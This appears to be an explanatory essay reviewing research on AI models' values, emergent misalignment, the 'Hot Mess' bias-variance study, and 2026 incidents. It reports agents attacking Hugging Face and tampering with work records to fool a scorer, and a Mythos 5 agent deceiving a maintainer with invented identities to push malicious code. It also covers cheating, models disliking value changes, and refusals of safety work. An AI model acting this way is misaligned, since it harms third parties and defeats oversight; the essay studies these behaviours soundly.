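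There are simpler explanations, however. A person who hates poverty would dislike the thought of coming to prefer getting a kayak to reducing poverty, even if they had no plan to resist persuasion. Noisy answers also weaken any measured correlation, so a dislike shared by models of every size would be easier to detect in the larger ones, whose answers are less noisy. Mazeika and colleagues say their results do not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

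### The price of a life

The paper's most striking results concern OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. To find out how it weighed different people's lives, the researchers varied the number of lives saved in each country and fitted a curve:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

On a logarithmic utility curve, going from one life to ten adds as much utility as going from ten to a hundred. Comparing such curves implied that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some people.

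These exchange rates depend heavily on *a*, which measures how much the number of lives affects a model's choices. Suppose *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 0.7 higher for Japan. One Japanese life then matches *N* American lives when ln *N* = 0.7, so *N* is about 2. If *a* is only 0.3 for both, the same gap in *b* gives 0.3 ln *N* = 0.7, and *N* is about 10. So a mild preference for one country can produce an alarming exchange rate when the number of lives barely affects the model's choices. The researchers discarded curves that fitted badly, but a nearly flat curve can fit very well and so be kept.

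The comparison between GPT-4o and a middle-class American is also hard to interpret because the researchers measured wellbeing in quality-adjusted life years, which are years of life weighted by health. It isn't clear what a healthy year of life would be for GPT-4o, or what the model was choosing when it chose one.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether the ranking of countries came from forcing the model to choose. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the original comparison, this time on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. GPT-4o picked "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, a ranking reappeared.

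This criticism is serious, but it doesn't fully explain GPT-4o's lean. If the model had been completely indifferent, its forced choices should have averaged out to an even split. It may also have learned that neutrality is the acceptable answer to such questions. Its forced choices show which way it leans when it can't stay neutral, so whether they predict its conduct better than its neutral answers do depends on whether the decision allows neutrality. An AI drafting a policy on medical aid can treat all countries alike, but an AI with one available ambulance and two callers has to choose between them.

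Khan and colleagues also found that trivial changes of format, such as reversing the order of the answer options, often shifted five leading models' answers to survey questions by more than the typical difference between countries. Mazeika and colleagues, by contrast, found that GPT-4o and its smaller version each ranked outcomes in much the same way across seven languages and several wordings of the question. Both results are plausible, because a ranking that runs from an asteroid impact to a reduction in poverty can be stable overall even if close comparisons within it, such as between the values of lives in different countries, are not.

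Other researchers have since confirmed that models' forced choices are consistent. Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, asked GPT-5.1 to compare 144 classroom scenarios in every possible pair, ten times each. In 99.78 per cent of the sets of three scenarios he sampled, the choices were not circular. But many of the comparisons were easy, because he had written a third of the scenarios to embody a teaching principle and another third to contradict one. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to some of the choices made by seven newer models, and the utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the remaining choices. Neither study compared models by size, included questions about changes to a model's values, or repeated the test of self-regard. The findings on those points seem to rest on the original paper alone.

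### Closer to the average human judgment

Comparing models' moral judgments with people's tests the effect of size more directly. The Moral Machine experiment collected 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories about a self-driving car that can't avoid killing someone. Participants decided, for example, whether it should hit an old pedestrian or a young one, or someone crossing legally or someone crossing illegally.

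Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 versions of language models, from 270 million to a trillion parameters, on up to 10,000 such dilemmas. For each of nine factors, including age, social status and species, he calculated how much it changed the probability that a model would spare someone. He then measured the distance between the model's nine numbers and the human averages. Suppose, using only two factors, that being young raises the chance of being spared by 0.5 in human decisions and 0.2 in a model's, while being human rather than a pet raises it by 0.4 in human decisions and 0.8 in the model's. The differences are 0.3 and 0.4, so the distance is √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.

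The distance *D* fell as the number of parameters *S* rose, roughly following a power law:

*D* ∝ *S*^(−0.10)

Multiplying a model's parameters by ten reduces its distance from the human average by about 21 per cent (a factor of 10^(−0.10)). Multiplying them by a thousand roughly halves the distance (10^(−0.30)). Reducing it to a tenth would take ten billion times as many parameters. If the largest model that Takemoto tested had a trillion, a model at a tenth of its distance would need 10²², so growth in size alone would be an impractically slow way to reach the human average.

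Size accounted for only about half of the variation in distance from people (on a logarithmic scale), and the sizes used for closed commercial models are outsiders' estimates. Models that reason at length before answering were closer to people, especially if they were small. Takemoto found no additional effect of release date, but 95 per cent of the models came out within two years of each other, which is probably too short a time to reveal one.

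This measure could not detect a model whose morality was better than ours. A model gets the best possible score, a distance of zero, by copying the human average. If people tend to spare a business executive before a homeless man, a model that ignored social status would score worse than one that shared the prejudice. A model much more moral than people and one much less moral could be equally far from the average. The power law is therefore evidence that larger models imitate typical human judgments more closely, but we can't use it to predict whether a superintelligence would treat us well.

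### At the edge of the human range

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study with different results, compared 106 models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey. The researchers asked each model 150,000 questions and converted the human and model answers into scores for ten basic values, such as power, tradition, achievement and self-direction. On these scores, each country forms a cloud of points, one for each person, and each model forms a cloud from its repeated answers.

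The researchers measured the distance between clouds using both their centres and their spread. The two most dissimilar countries were 0.484 apart, but most of the models were further than that from even the *nearest* country. About 92 per cent of the squared distance came from the position of the centres. The models' answers were also unusually uniform. Of 21 representative models, 11 varied less across all their answers than people within any country did.

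Zhang and colleagues describe the models' values as idealised and place them at the socially approved edge of what people value. They sometimes put the models outside the human range and sometimes at its edge. The difference matters less than it seems, because they measure each model's distance from whole populations. Among individuals, many of the leading models come closest to what the researchers call the "Dynamic Challenger", who scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. About one person in ten fits that description, but no country consists mainly of such people.

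These results don't contradict the Moral Machine study. People largely agree that it is better to save five lives than one, so a model can approach the average human answer on dilemmas of that kind and still answer as an unusually high-minded person would when asked how to live. Extrapolating from one measure therefore gives a different prediction than extrapolating from the other.

*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that The Economist gave the World Values Survey to 25 leading models. The three researchers used a different survey, which covers what people think the world is like rather than what they think matters in it. Its 18 statements measure whether someone thinks the world is good, safe, enticing (full of things worth exploring) and alive (as opposed to mechanical and indifferent). The researchers gave the survey ten times to each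 of eight models and compared the answers with those of 5,171 adults.

On average, the models rated the world lower than people did on all four scales. The gap was widest for "alive" and narrowest for "enticing". A low score for "alive" isn't necessarily pessimistic, since many scientists would also say the universe has no intentions. But the models also rated the world as less safe and less good. An idealist may hold such views too, so these ratings fit the findings of Zhang and colleagues better than they might appear to.

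Claude Opus 5, one of the two most advanced models in the study, scored near the human mean for "good", "safe" and "enticing". GPT-4.1 nano, a small and cheap model, scored lowest for "good" and "safe". This difference may be due more to how Anthropic trains its models than to their size, because Lopez-Sola and colleagues don't list the other advanced model, GPT-5.6 Sol, among those that stood apart from the group.

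### Changing the training and keeping the size

Researchers can separate the effects of size and training by comparing models of the same size that were trained differently. Lopez-Sola and colleagues did this with the pretrained and post-trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which both have 70 billion parameters. The pretrained version was within the human range for "good", "safe" and "alive", and just below it for "enticing". The post-trained version scored significantly lower for "good", "safe" and "alive", and fell below the human range on all three.

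The result fits loosely with Anthropic's finding that post-training made the "gloomy" and "broody" vectors more active in Claude Sonnet 4.5. But it comes from only one pair of models, and the pretrained version may have looked human because it was continuing the questionnaire as a typical person might. Training also didn't entirely fix the answers, since a 171-word instruction about mindfulness and boundless care made the models rate the world as safer and more alive.

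Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's preferences. They simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model answer as people with profiles drawn from the United States census, then trained a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters on the assembly's choices. After two passes through about 10,000 examples, the share of test questions on which the Llama model agreed with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. Real citizens might have chosen differently, but the experiment shows that training can easily change a small model's stated preferences.

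Training can also change far more than developers intend. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models stayed the same size, but they began to misbehave on subjects unrelated to code. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

One explanation is that the training changes the character the model plays. In human writing, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's software is probably untrustworthy in other ways too. So a small change that makes the model play a worse person may fit the new examples better than a separate rule about code would. If this is right, the models misbehaved broadly because they learned from human writing which vices tend to go together.

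In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) later tested the usual remedies. They first tried mixing the flawed code with ordinary helpful conversations. The models trained on this mixture seemed almost completely safe on ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. But when the researchers told them to write their answers as Python code, which resembled the bad examples, the misconduct returned.

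| Model | Flawed code in the training mix | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers when told to use the Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which the fish dishes, a fifth of the total, contained poison. When a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

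Two other remedies had similar flaws. Some models that had learned to write flawed code still misbehaved when given code-like prompts, even after further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The researchers also tried *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction presenting the bad behaviour as acceptable to the training examples, so that training is less likely to give the model a bad character. This removed the misconduct on ordinary questions, but prompts that resembled the instruction could bring it back, even if they meant the opposite. The remedies reduced misconduct, but developers who looked only at the ordinary questions would have missed most of the problem. Dubiński and colleagues describe their experiments as small and artificial.

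### How much is due to size?

The evidence that training changes models' values is stronger than the evidence that size does, because researchers changed the training while holding size fixed. The evidence for size comes mostly from comparing finished models that differ in many other ways. For example, developers may give their larger models more text, better data or more careful post-training. Takemoto reduced this problem by allowing for differences between model families and found that the effect of size remained. However, he tested almost entirely post-trained models, so he could not separate the effects of size and post-training within each family.

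The comparison by Zhang and colleagues also gives little evidence that greater capability pushes values in one direction. GPT-3.5 and the much more capable GPT-4.1 were almost equally far from the human reference point, at 1.08 and 1.03. Claude Opus 4.6 was much closer, at 0.61, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was much further away, at 1.51. The differences between companies' models were far greater than the difference between OpenAI's two.

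Most likely, size mainly affects how consistently a model applies its values, while training largely determines what those values are. This would explain why consistency rose with capability across many model families, while a modest amount of further training could make a model more favorable to a citizens' assembly or to Nazis. But size may also partly determine the values themselves, because a larger model may learn subtler human judgments from the same text, as the Moral Machine results suggest.

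If this account is right, we can't forecast a superintelligence's values by extrapolating from small models to large ones, because the trend would depend on what developers did at each step. The experiments in which training easily changed a model's values used models that did not act to keep them. If models' growing dislike of having their values changed is real, and a future system acts on it, training might have less influence just as the values become more consistent and more consequential. A researcher could test this by giving the same corrective training to models of one design at several sizes and measuring how many examples each needs before its choices change.

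### Answers and actions

Models' answers matter more if they have a bearing on what the models do. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether they do in seven models. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant abstract or a report on a technical failure, or to translate a passage from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if its work was judged the best. In one version of the task, the outcome was one the model had ranked highly, such as saving people of a favoured nationality, and in the other it was one the model had ranked low. Other language models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version each came from.

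Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than a contest with nothing at stake. The models could do better, because their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers simply urged them to make an effort. Telling a model that it was "world-class" rather than "skilled" also helped, and that work won 61.2 per cent of the time.

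A harmful cause was the only kind of outcome that affected the models' work. If success would fund something harmful, the models sometimes refused, and the work they did produce beat work done for no stated cause only 40.5 per cent of the time. The researchers had picked causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, so the aversions that affected the work were probably instilled on purpose. The preferences the models showed in forced choices had no detectable effect.

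Zhou and Ackerman conclude that odd preferences in a questionnaire are not necessarily a safety concern. That is reasonable for the preferences and models they tested, but they did not test the most advanced models. A preference can also affect choices without affecting effort. A magistrate who prefers one charity to another may write no better judgments when the favourite stands to gain, but still send it money when asked to choose. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Katarina Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted which donations they advised people to make, but had mixed or no effects on the quality of the models' work. A test of whether a model would favour some people over others should therefore have it divide something among them.

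## Whether more capable systems misbehave with a consistent purpose

If a model's stated preferences have little effect on its work, we may learn more from how it misbehaves. A machine with a purpose of its own, such as Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, should go wrong in much the same direction every time, while one that is only unreliable should go wrong differently on each attempt. In the 2023 essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. If he is right, a superintelligence would be more likely to harm people by accident than by carrying out a plan.

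In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues tested this idea on language models. They measured how much of a model's error comes from consistent mistakes and how much from inconsistency, and whether the balance changes as models become more capable.

### Two ways of being wrong

A clock that is always ten minutes fast is wrong in a consistent way. A clock that is ten minutes fast on half of all days and ten minutes slow on the rest is just as wrong each day, but right on average. Statisticians call the first kind of error *bias* and the second *variance*. If they square the errors before averaging them, the two parts add up to the total:

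error = bias² + variance

Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 for the first clock and 1 for the second.

These quantities have a simple meaning in the study's coding tasks, where a model's program either passes or fails each test. If a model has a probability *p* of passing a particular test on each attempt, its error is 1 − *p*, its squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). The squared bias is the chance that the model would fail the test on two separate attempts, and the variance is the chance that it would fail on the first and pass on the second. For a whole set of tests, error-incoherence is the chance that a new attempt would pass a test picked at random from the model's failures.

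Here are two imaginary models, one of which fails 40 per cent of the time and the other only 10 per cent.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Squared bias | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Variance | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Error-incoherence | 0.25 | 0.60 |

A fresh attempt would fix a quarter of the weaker model's failures and 60 per cent of the stronger model's. By this measure the stronger model is much less coherent, even though its bias and variance are both lower. This is because its bias has fallen further than its variance. A rise in error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model has become more erratic.

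### What grew with effort and what grew with size

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes, such as whether they would accept changes to their objectives. The researchers collected at least 30 attempts at each.

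The clearest result was that errors became less consistent the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took. Harder questions take longer, so to check whether difficulty explained this, the researchers divided the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, it switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was extreme, but it suggests that a model can discuss its own disconnection at length without having a settled attitude to it.

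Model size had a less regular effect. Larger Qwen3 models, up to 32 billion parameters, made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were about as consistent or less so, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They found a similar pattern in Google's Gemma 3 models but not in Meta's Llama 3. Reasoning length predicted a model's error-incoherence better than its size did.

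The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seemed to learn the right target before they learned to reach it reliably. If large models learn real goals in the same order, a capable system might have the right goal and still make mistakes in pursuing it. But these networks had only one goal, which the researchers had specified exactly.

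Inconsistent errors are often easy to reduce. Averaging several independent answers from a model divides the variance by the number of answers and leaves the bias unchanged. Averaging six answers would cut the stronger model's variance from 0.06 to 0.01 and its total error from 0.10 to 0.05. This doesn't help with actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email, because a system can't take several such actions and average them.

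The paper also includes a survey that Sohl-Dickstein ran for his 2023 essay. Four people drew up lists of AI models, non-human organisms, famous people and human institutions, 60 entries in all. Five others ranked the entries by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence, meaning how well each one's behaviour fits a single consistent set of goals. Nobody ranked both qualities or knew the hypothesis. Entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, and this held separately for living creatures, AI models and institutions.

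Eleven people's impressions are weak evidence about intelligence in general. One reader of a later critique, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, pointed out that the question about coherence mixes having one simple goal with not undermining oneself. A thermostat has a simpler goal than Google, so it may look more coherent, but Google is better at achieving its goals. The survey may show only that people find it harder to summarise the goals of more intelligent things.

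### The inference to superintelligence

The critique, made in a LessWrong post, is that error-incoherence ignores the size of the error. In the post's example, a model has a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth. Nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as extremely incoherent, although it hardly ever misses its target. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as extremely coherent. The critic asks why the first model's high incoherence score should reassure anyone that it won't pursue goals contrary to our interests.

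One of the paper's researchers replied that such a model would still be safer than one with the opposite balance, because when it departed from what its developers had trained it to do, different copies would depart in different directions, and so would the same copy at different times. This is a fair point, but as the researcher acknowledged, it doesn't help if the developers trained the model towards the wrong thing.

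The post also argues that the paper assumes away *deceptive schemers*, systems that behave well under test while secretly pursuing another goal. The researcher answered that a schemer would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted, which is bias. That is true of its conduct as a whole, but a schemer that answered every test question correctly would make no errors on the test, so there would be no bias to measure there.

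Another of the researchers accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications, "especially for superintelligence". They suggested calling the quantity something like "cross-sample error-consistency", and distinguished it from whether a model's errors are consistent *within* a single attempt, which the paper did not study. The distinction matters because an agent that misbehaves in only one run out of ten might still pursue a single bad aim throughout that run. The team then revised its blog summary.

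The researchers still defend extrapolating from measurements, which they trust more than thought experiments, because trends in small models' errors have often continued in much larger ones. But the trend they found most reliably was with the length of reasoning, not with intelligence. The evidence on model size includes opposite results for easy and hard questions, so it gives little guidance on how consistent a superintelligence's errors would be. Readers of the post added that companies are working hard to make models succeed at long projects. The researcher replied that this work reduces total error without targeting either kind, so we can't tell from the effort alone which kind will remain.

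*The Hot Mess of AI* describes an important exception. Bias can arise because a model departs from its training objective, or because the objective departs from what its developers wanted. In these experiments the objective was the right answer, so there was little bias of the second kind. Hägele and colleagues worry that this kind would become the main source of error wherever developers specify the objective badly, since greater capability reduces the other errors but not this one. A very capable model would then consistently achieve something its developers didn't want.

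### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure the hacking skill of tens of thousands of AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. The agents were meant to work alone, but some found a way to leave messages for one another, and hundreds went on to break into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had planned this, whereas researchers had deliberately built the temptation into the staged blackmail scenario.

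Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated with a colleague from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack. The agents included copies of GPT-5.6 Sol and of an unreleased model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent.

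Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They soon found an improper way to produce the answers, but they believed that a scorer would read the records of their work and reject any answer they had not earned. They therefore looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

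METR had other AI agents read the reasoning of 100 participants that joined during the busiest hour and label their motives. Most participants had several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
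| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the system they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

About 60 per cent seemed to be motivated mainly by understanding the scorer, and about 30 per cent by finding solutions or other agents' work. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, so the exact counts are uncertain. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis would predict the interest in infrastructure and credentials, because both are useful for many purposes.

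The attack seems at first to contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, which predicts that failures will be least consistent when AI systems work for a long time on very hard tasks. These agents worked for days on such tasks, yet hundreds of them pursued much the same aim and divided the labour. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the message board for at least four hours joined the attack soon after it began.

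But the 700 agents read one another's messages, so we can't conclude that each would have misbehaved on its own. They were also a small minority of the agents that OpenAI launched, and we don't know how many of the others would have joined the board if they had found it.

Agents also raised false alarms and apologised for them, announced patterns that others soon disproved, and crashed their own runs in failed experiments. Many had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help, and hoped only to find something interesting. They still kept their shared aim, perhaps because when one agent failed, others could read what had happened and carry on. Communication seems to have limited the effect of individual errors on the group, roughly as averaging does for a single model's answers.

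The attack fits the paper's exception better than its main prediction. OpenAI wanted to know whether the agents could hack a particular program by a particular route, but the agents worked quite consistently toward a passing score instead.

### How the agents regarded people

The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server, not Hugging Face's systems. Some asked whether taking part was ethical, but METR found that such doubts rarely changed what they did. One agent explained why it was going on, writing, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

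A few agents held back. One decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept using stolen access but avoided anything that might delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third could have emailed a real researcher to ask for a private dataset. It asked the message board for consent, and did not send the email after another agent vetoed it as an attempt to manipulate someone outside the test. So, at least on that occasion, agents that were willing to join a break-in were not willing to deceive a particular person.

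None of the agents tried to tell a human what was happening. A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six in which an agent considered it. One agent thought that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no obvious way to report anything and did not look for one. Some posted their concerns on the message board instead, as if the board had the authority to deal with them.

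The agents also hid things, mainly from automated systems. At least a fifth showed clear interest in altering the records of their own work, and in the cases METR examined, the aim was to fool the automated scorer. Their reasoning often dealt with getting past automatic security checks, but rarely with avoiding human notice. METR could not rule out stronger examples that its AI assistants had missed. It also did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

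### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Later the same month, agents tested by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, showed less restraint towards a real person. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise by seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

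In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the volunteers who maintained the project and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

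AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so ordinary users would not meet these conditions. OpenAI points out that nobody had told the agents what they could and could not do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because other agents behaved the same way with all the instructions they needed. The technical report, which Willison quotes, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. If it thought the maintainer was part of the exercise, its conduct is much weaker evidence of its attitude to humans.

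These runs show why consistency between attempts is different from consistency of purpose. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs contained unsanctioned actions. If we count those runs as failures, a fresh attempt would have gone properly about 79 per cent of the time (34 out of 43), so the error-incoherence is 0.79. By the paper's measure most of this misconduct was incoherent, yet the agent that invented false identities pursued one aim with great persistence. (The figure is only illustrative, because some later agents found and reused accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them.)

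Inconsistency between runs is also less comforting when a developer runs many copies. If only one agent in a hundred behaved like this, a developer that launched 20,000 agents would have 200 doing so. If the agents could communicate, as those in the Hugging Face attack could, those 200 might also recruit some of the others.

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with software the target relies on.

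The difference between Astra and Sol doesn't show that misconduct grows with capability, and adding a third model helps only a little. If misconduct had nothing to do with capability, the more capable of two models would still behave worse half the time, and the most capable of three would still behave worst a third of the time. The evidence would be much stronger if misconduct rose with capability across five models, since chance alone would produce that order only once in 120 times. Astra and Sol also differ in their training, so even a real difference in their conduct might have another cause.

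A test that counts only successful attacks can also mix skill with willingness. Suppose two models each attempt an attack in 20 per cent of runs, and the more capable one succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts while the other succeeds in 25 per cent. The test will give rates of 18 and 5 per cent, though the models are equally willing to attack. The more capable model would still be a greater threat to the software's owner, but because of its skill rather than a stronger tendency to attack.

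The rate also depends heavily on the test. According to the LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, AISI found malicious actions, including simulated supply-chain attacks, in up to 12 per cent of Astra's runs when it was unclear whether the agent was allowed to use the internet. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that in separate AISI tests, every model tried to cheat at least occasionally. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. In the July incident, Sol had misbehaved in one run out of 35, a much lower rate than Mythos 5's. Which company's model looks worse therefore depends on the test and the model version.

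### Evidence that newer models behave better

OpenAI's own assessment suggests the opposite. The system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, based on the company's internal use, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* adds that in realistic browsing and office work, Astra was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get round controls. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI also reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time in one test, while Astra never did.

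Both sets of results could be accurate, since Astra may behave better than Sol in ordinary work and worse in difficult hacking exercises. An accountant who is always honest about her expenses may still cheat at a sport she badly wants to win, and most coding tasks don't present an agent with a security barrier between it and the internet. Developers can train a model on the situations they have thought of, so we might expect behavior to improve first in ordinary work.

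Critics doubt that the improvement is fundamental. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that the two less serious kinds of flag were almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol. The post argues that this is hard to explain unless OpenAI trained away the most visible failures one at a time and left their cause in place. That seems too strong, because OpenAI might have worked hardest on the failures that matter most. Another commentary, *GPT-6 Astra*, objects when either OpenAI or Anthropic bases a broad claim about a model's alignment on flags from everyday tasks. OpenAI itself acknowledges the further limit that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

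Independent researchers have also tested for sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues found no confirmed case of four leading models sabotaging safety research while working as coding assistants inside an AI laboratory. Two Anthropic models often refused to do the work, but a refusal is visible to the person who asked. A model with a settled plan to escape human control would have had good reason to interfere with this kind of research, so the result is some evidence against such a plan in these models.

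AI systems may also be able to help correct one another. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that automated researchers had mitigated ten alignment failures, which is evidence that such failures need not be permanent in capable models. This is less relevant to failures that nobody has noticed, since even an automated researcher has to identify a problem before working on it.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The July attack was therefore not unique, but we can't tell from this count whether misconduct is becoming more common, because agents are doing far more work than they used to and people are looking harder for incidents. To measure a trend, researchers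 would have to give the same tasks to a series of models and count attempts separately from successes.

### Cheating, loyalty and indifference

The nearest human comparison for the July agents may be a student who believes an exam question is impossible, hears that everyone else is cheating, and breaks into the examiner's office to look for the marking scheme. The agents knew the rule, had a grievance of sorts, and used their peers' behaviour as an excuse, which is a familiar way for people to reason. But students cheat for a grade that will be useful afterwards, whereas these agents had no careers, and their runs ended when they submitted their answers.

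Many also gave up their own chances to help the rest. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail, because the results would help agents still running. One with much of its budget left hesitated until others urged it to go ahead and it reasoned that it had almost no chance of succeeding anyway. This looks like loyalty, and it fits poorly with the idea that any capable agent will try to preserve itself. It is still consistent with the thesis of instrumental convergence, which treats survival only as a means to an end. An agent whose aim is for the group to pass may have good reason to sacrifice itself.

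The agents had no comparable loyalty to the people whose computers they used. Most treated Hugging Face as a place to search, much as Eden's motorway builders treat the ground under an anthill. METR's list of motives doesn't include hostility or resentment towards humans. The list isn't exhaustive, so some agents may have had such a motive, but wanting information about the scorer is enough to explain the attack. The agents' indifference wasn't complete, since an agent that cared nothing for people would have had no reason to veto the email.

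One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal account by one of the investigators, suggested that we may not need human motives to explain the system's behavior. On this view, the system was trying very hard to complete its task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do that. AISI gives a similar explanation of the Mythos 5 agent's deception. This explains what the agents were trying to achieve, but not the veto, the apologies or the excuse that everyone else was doing it.

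Human writing is a likely source of the reasons the agents gave for breaking rules. Reinforcement learning may have made the agents persistent in pursuing high scores, while pretraining taught them what people say when they talk themselves into breaking a rule. If so, their reasons could sound human even where something else was driving their conduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, sometimes wrote composed and methodical reasoning while steering towards "desperate" was making it cheat. Rewarding models for beating automatic checks may also change the character they play more broadly, as training on flawed code did in the experiments on emergent misalignment, but METR did not examine training.

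On 13 July, as Hugging Face and others were shutting the agents out, one of the last agents found that a service it had been using had stopped responding. It attributed this to maintenance or heavy traffic and decided to wait for the service to recover. A human intruder would probably have suspected that the defenders had cut off access.
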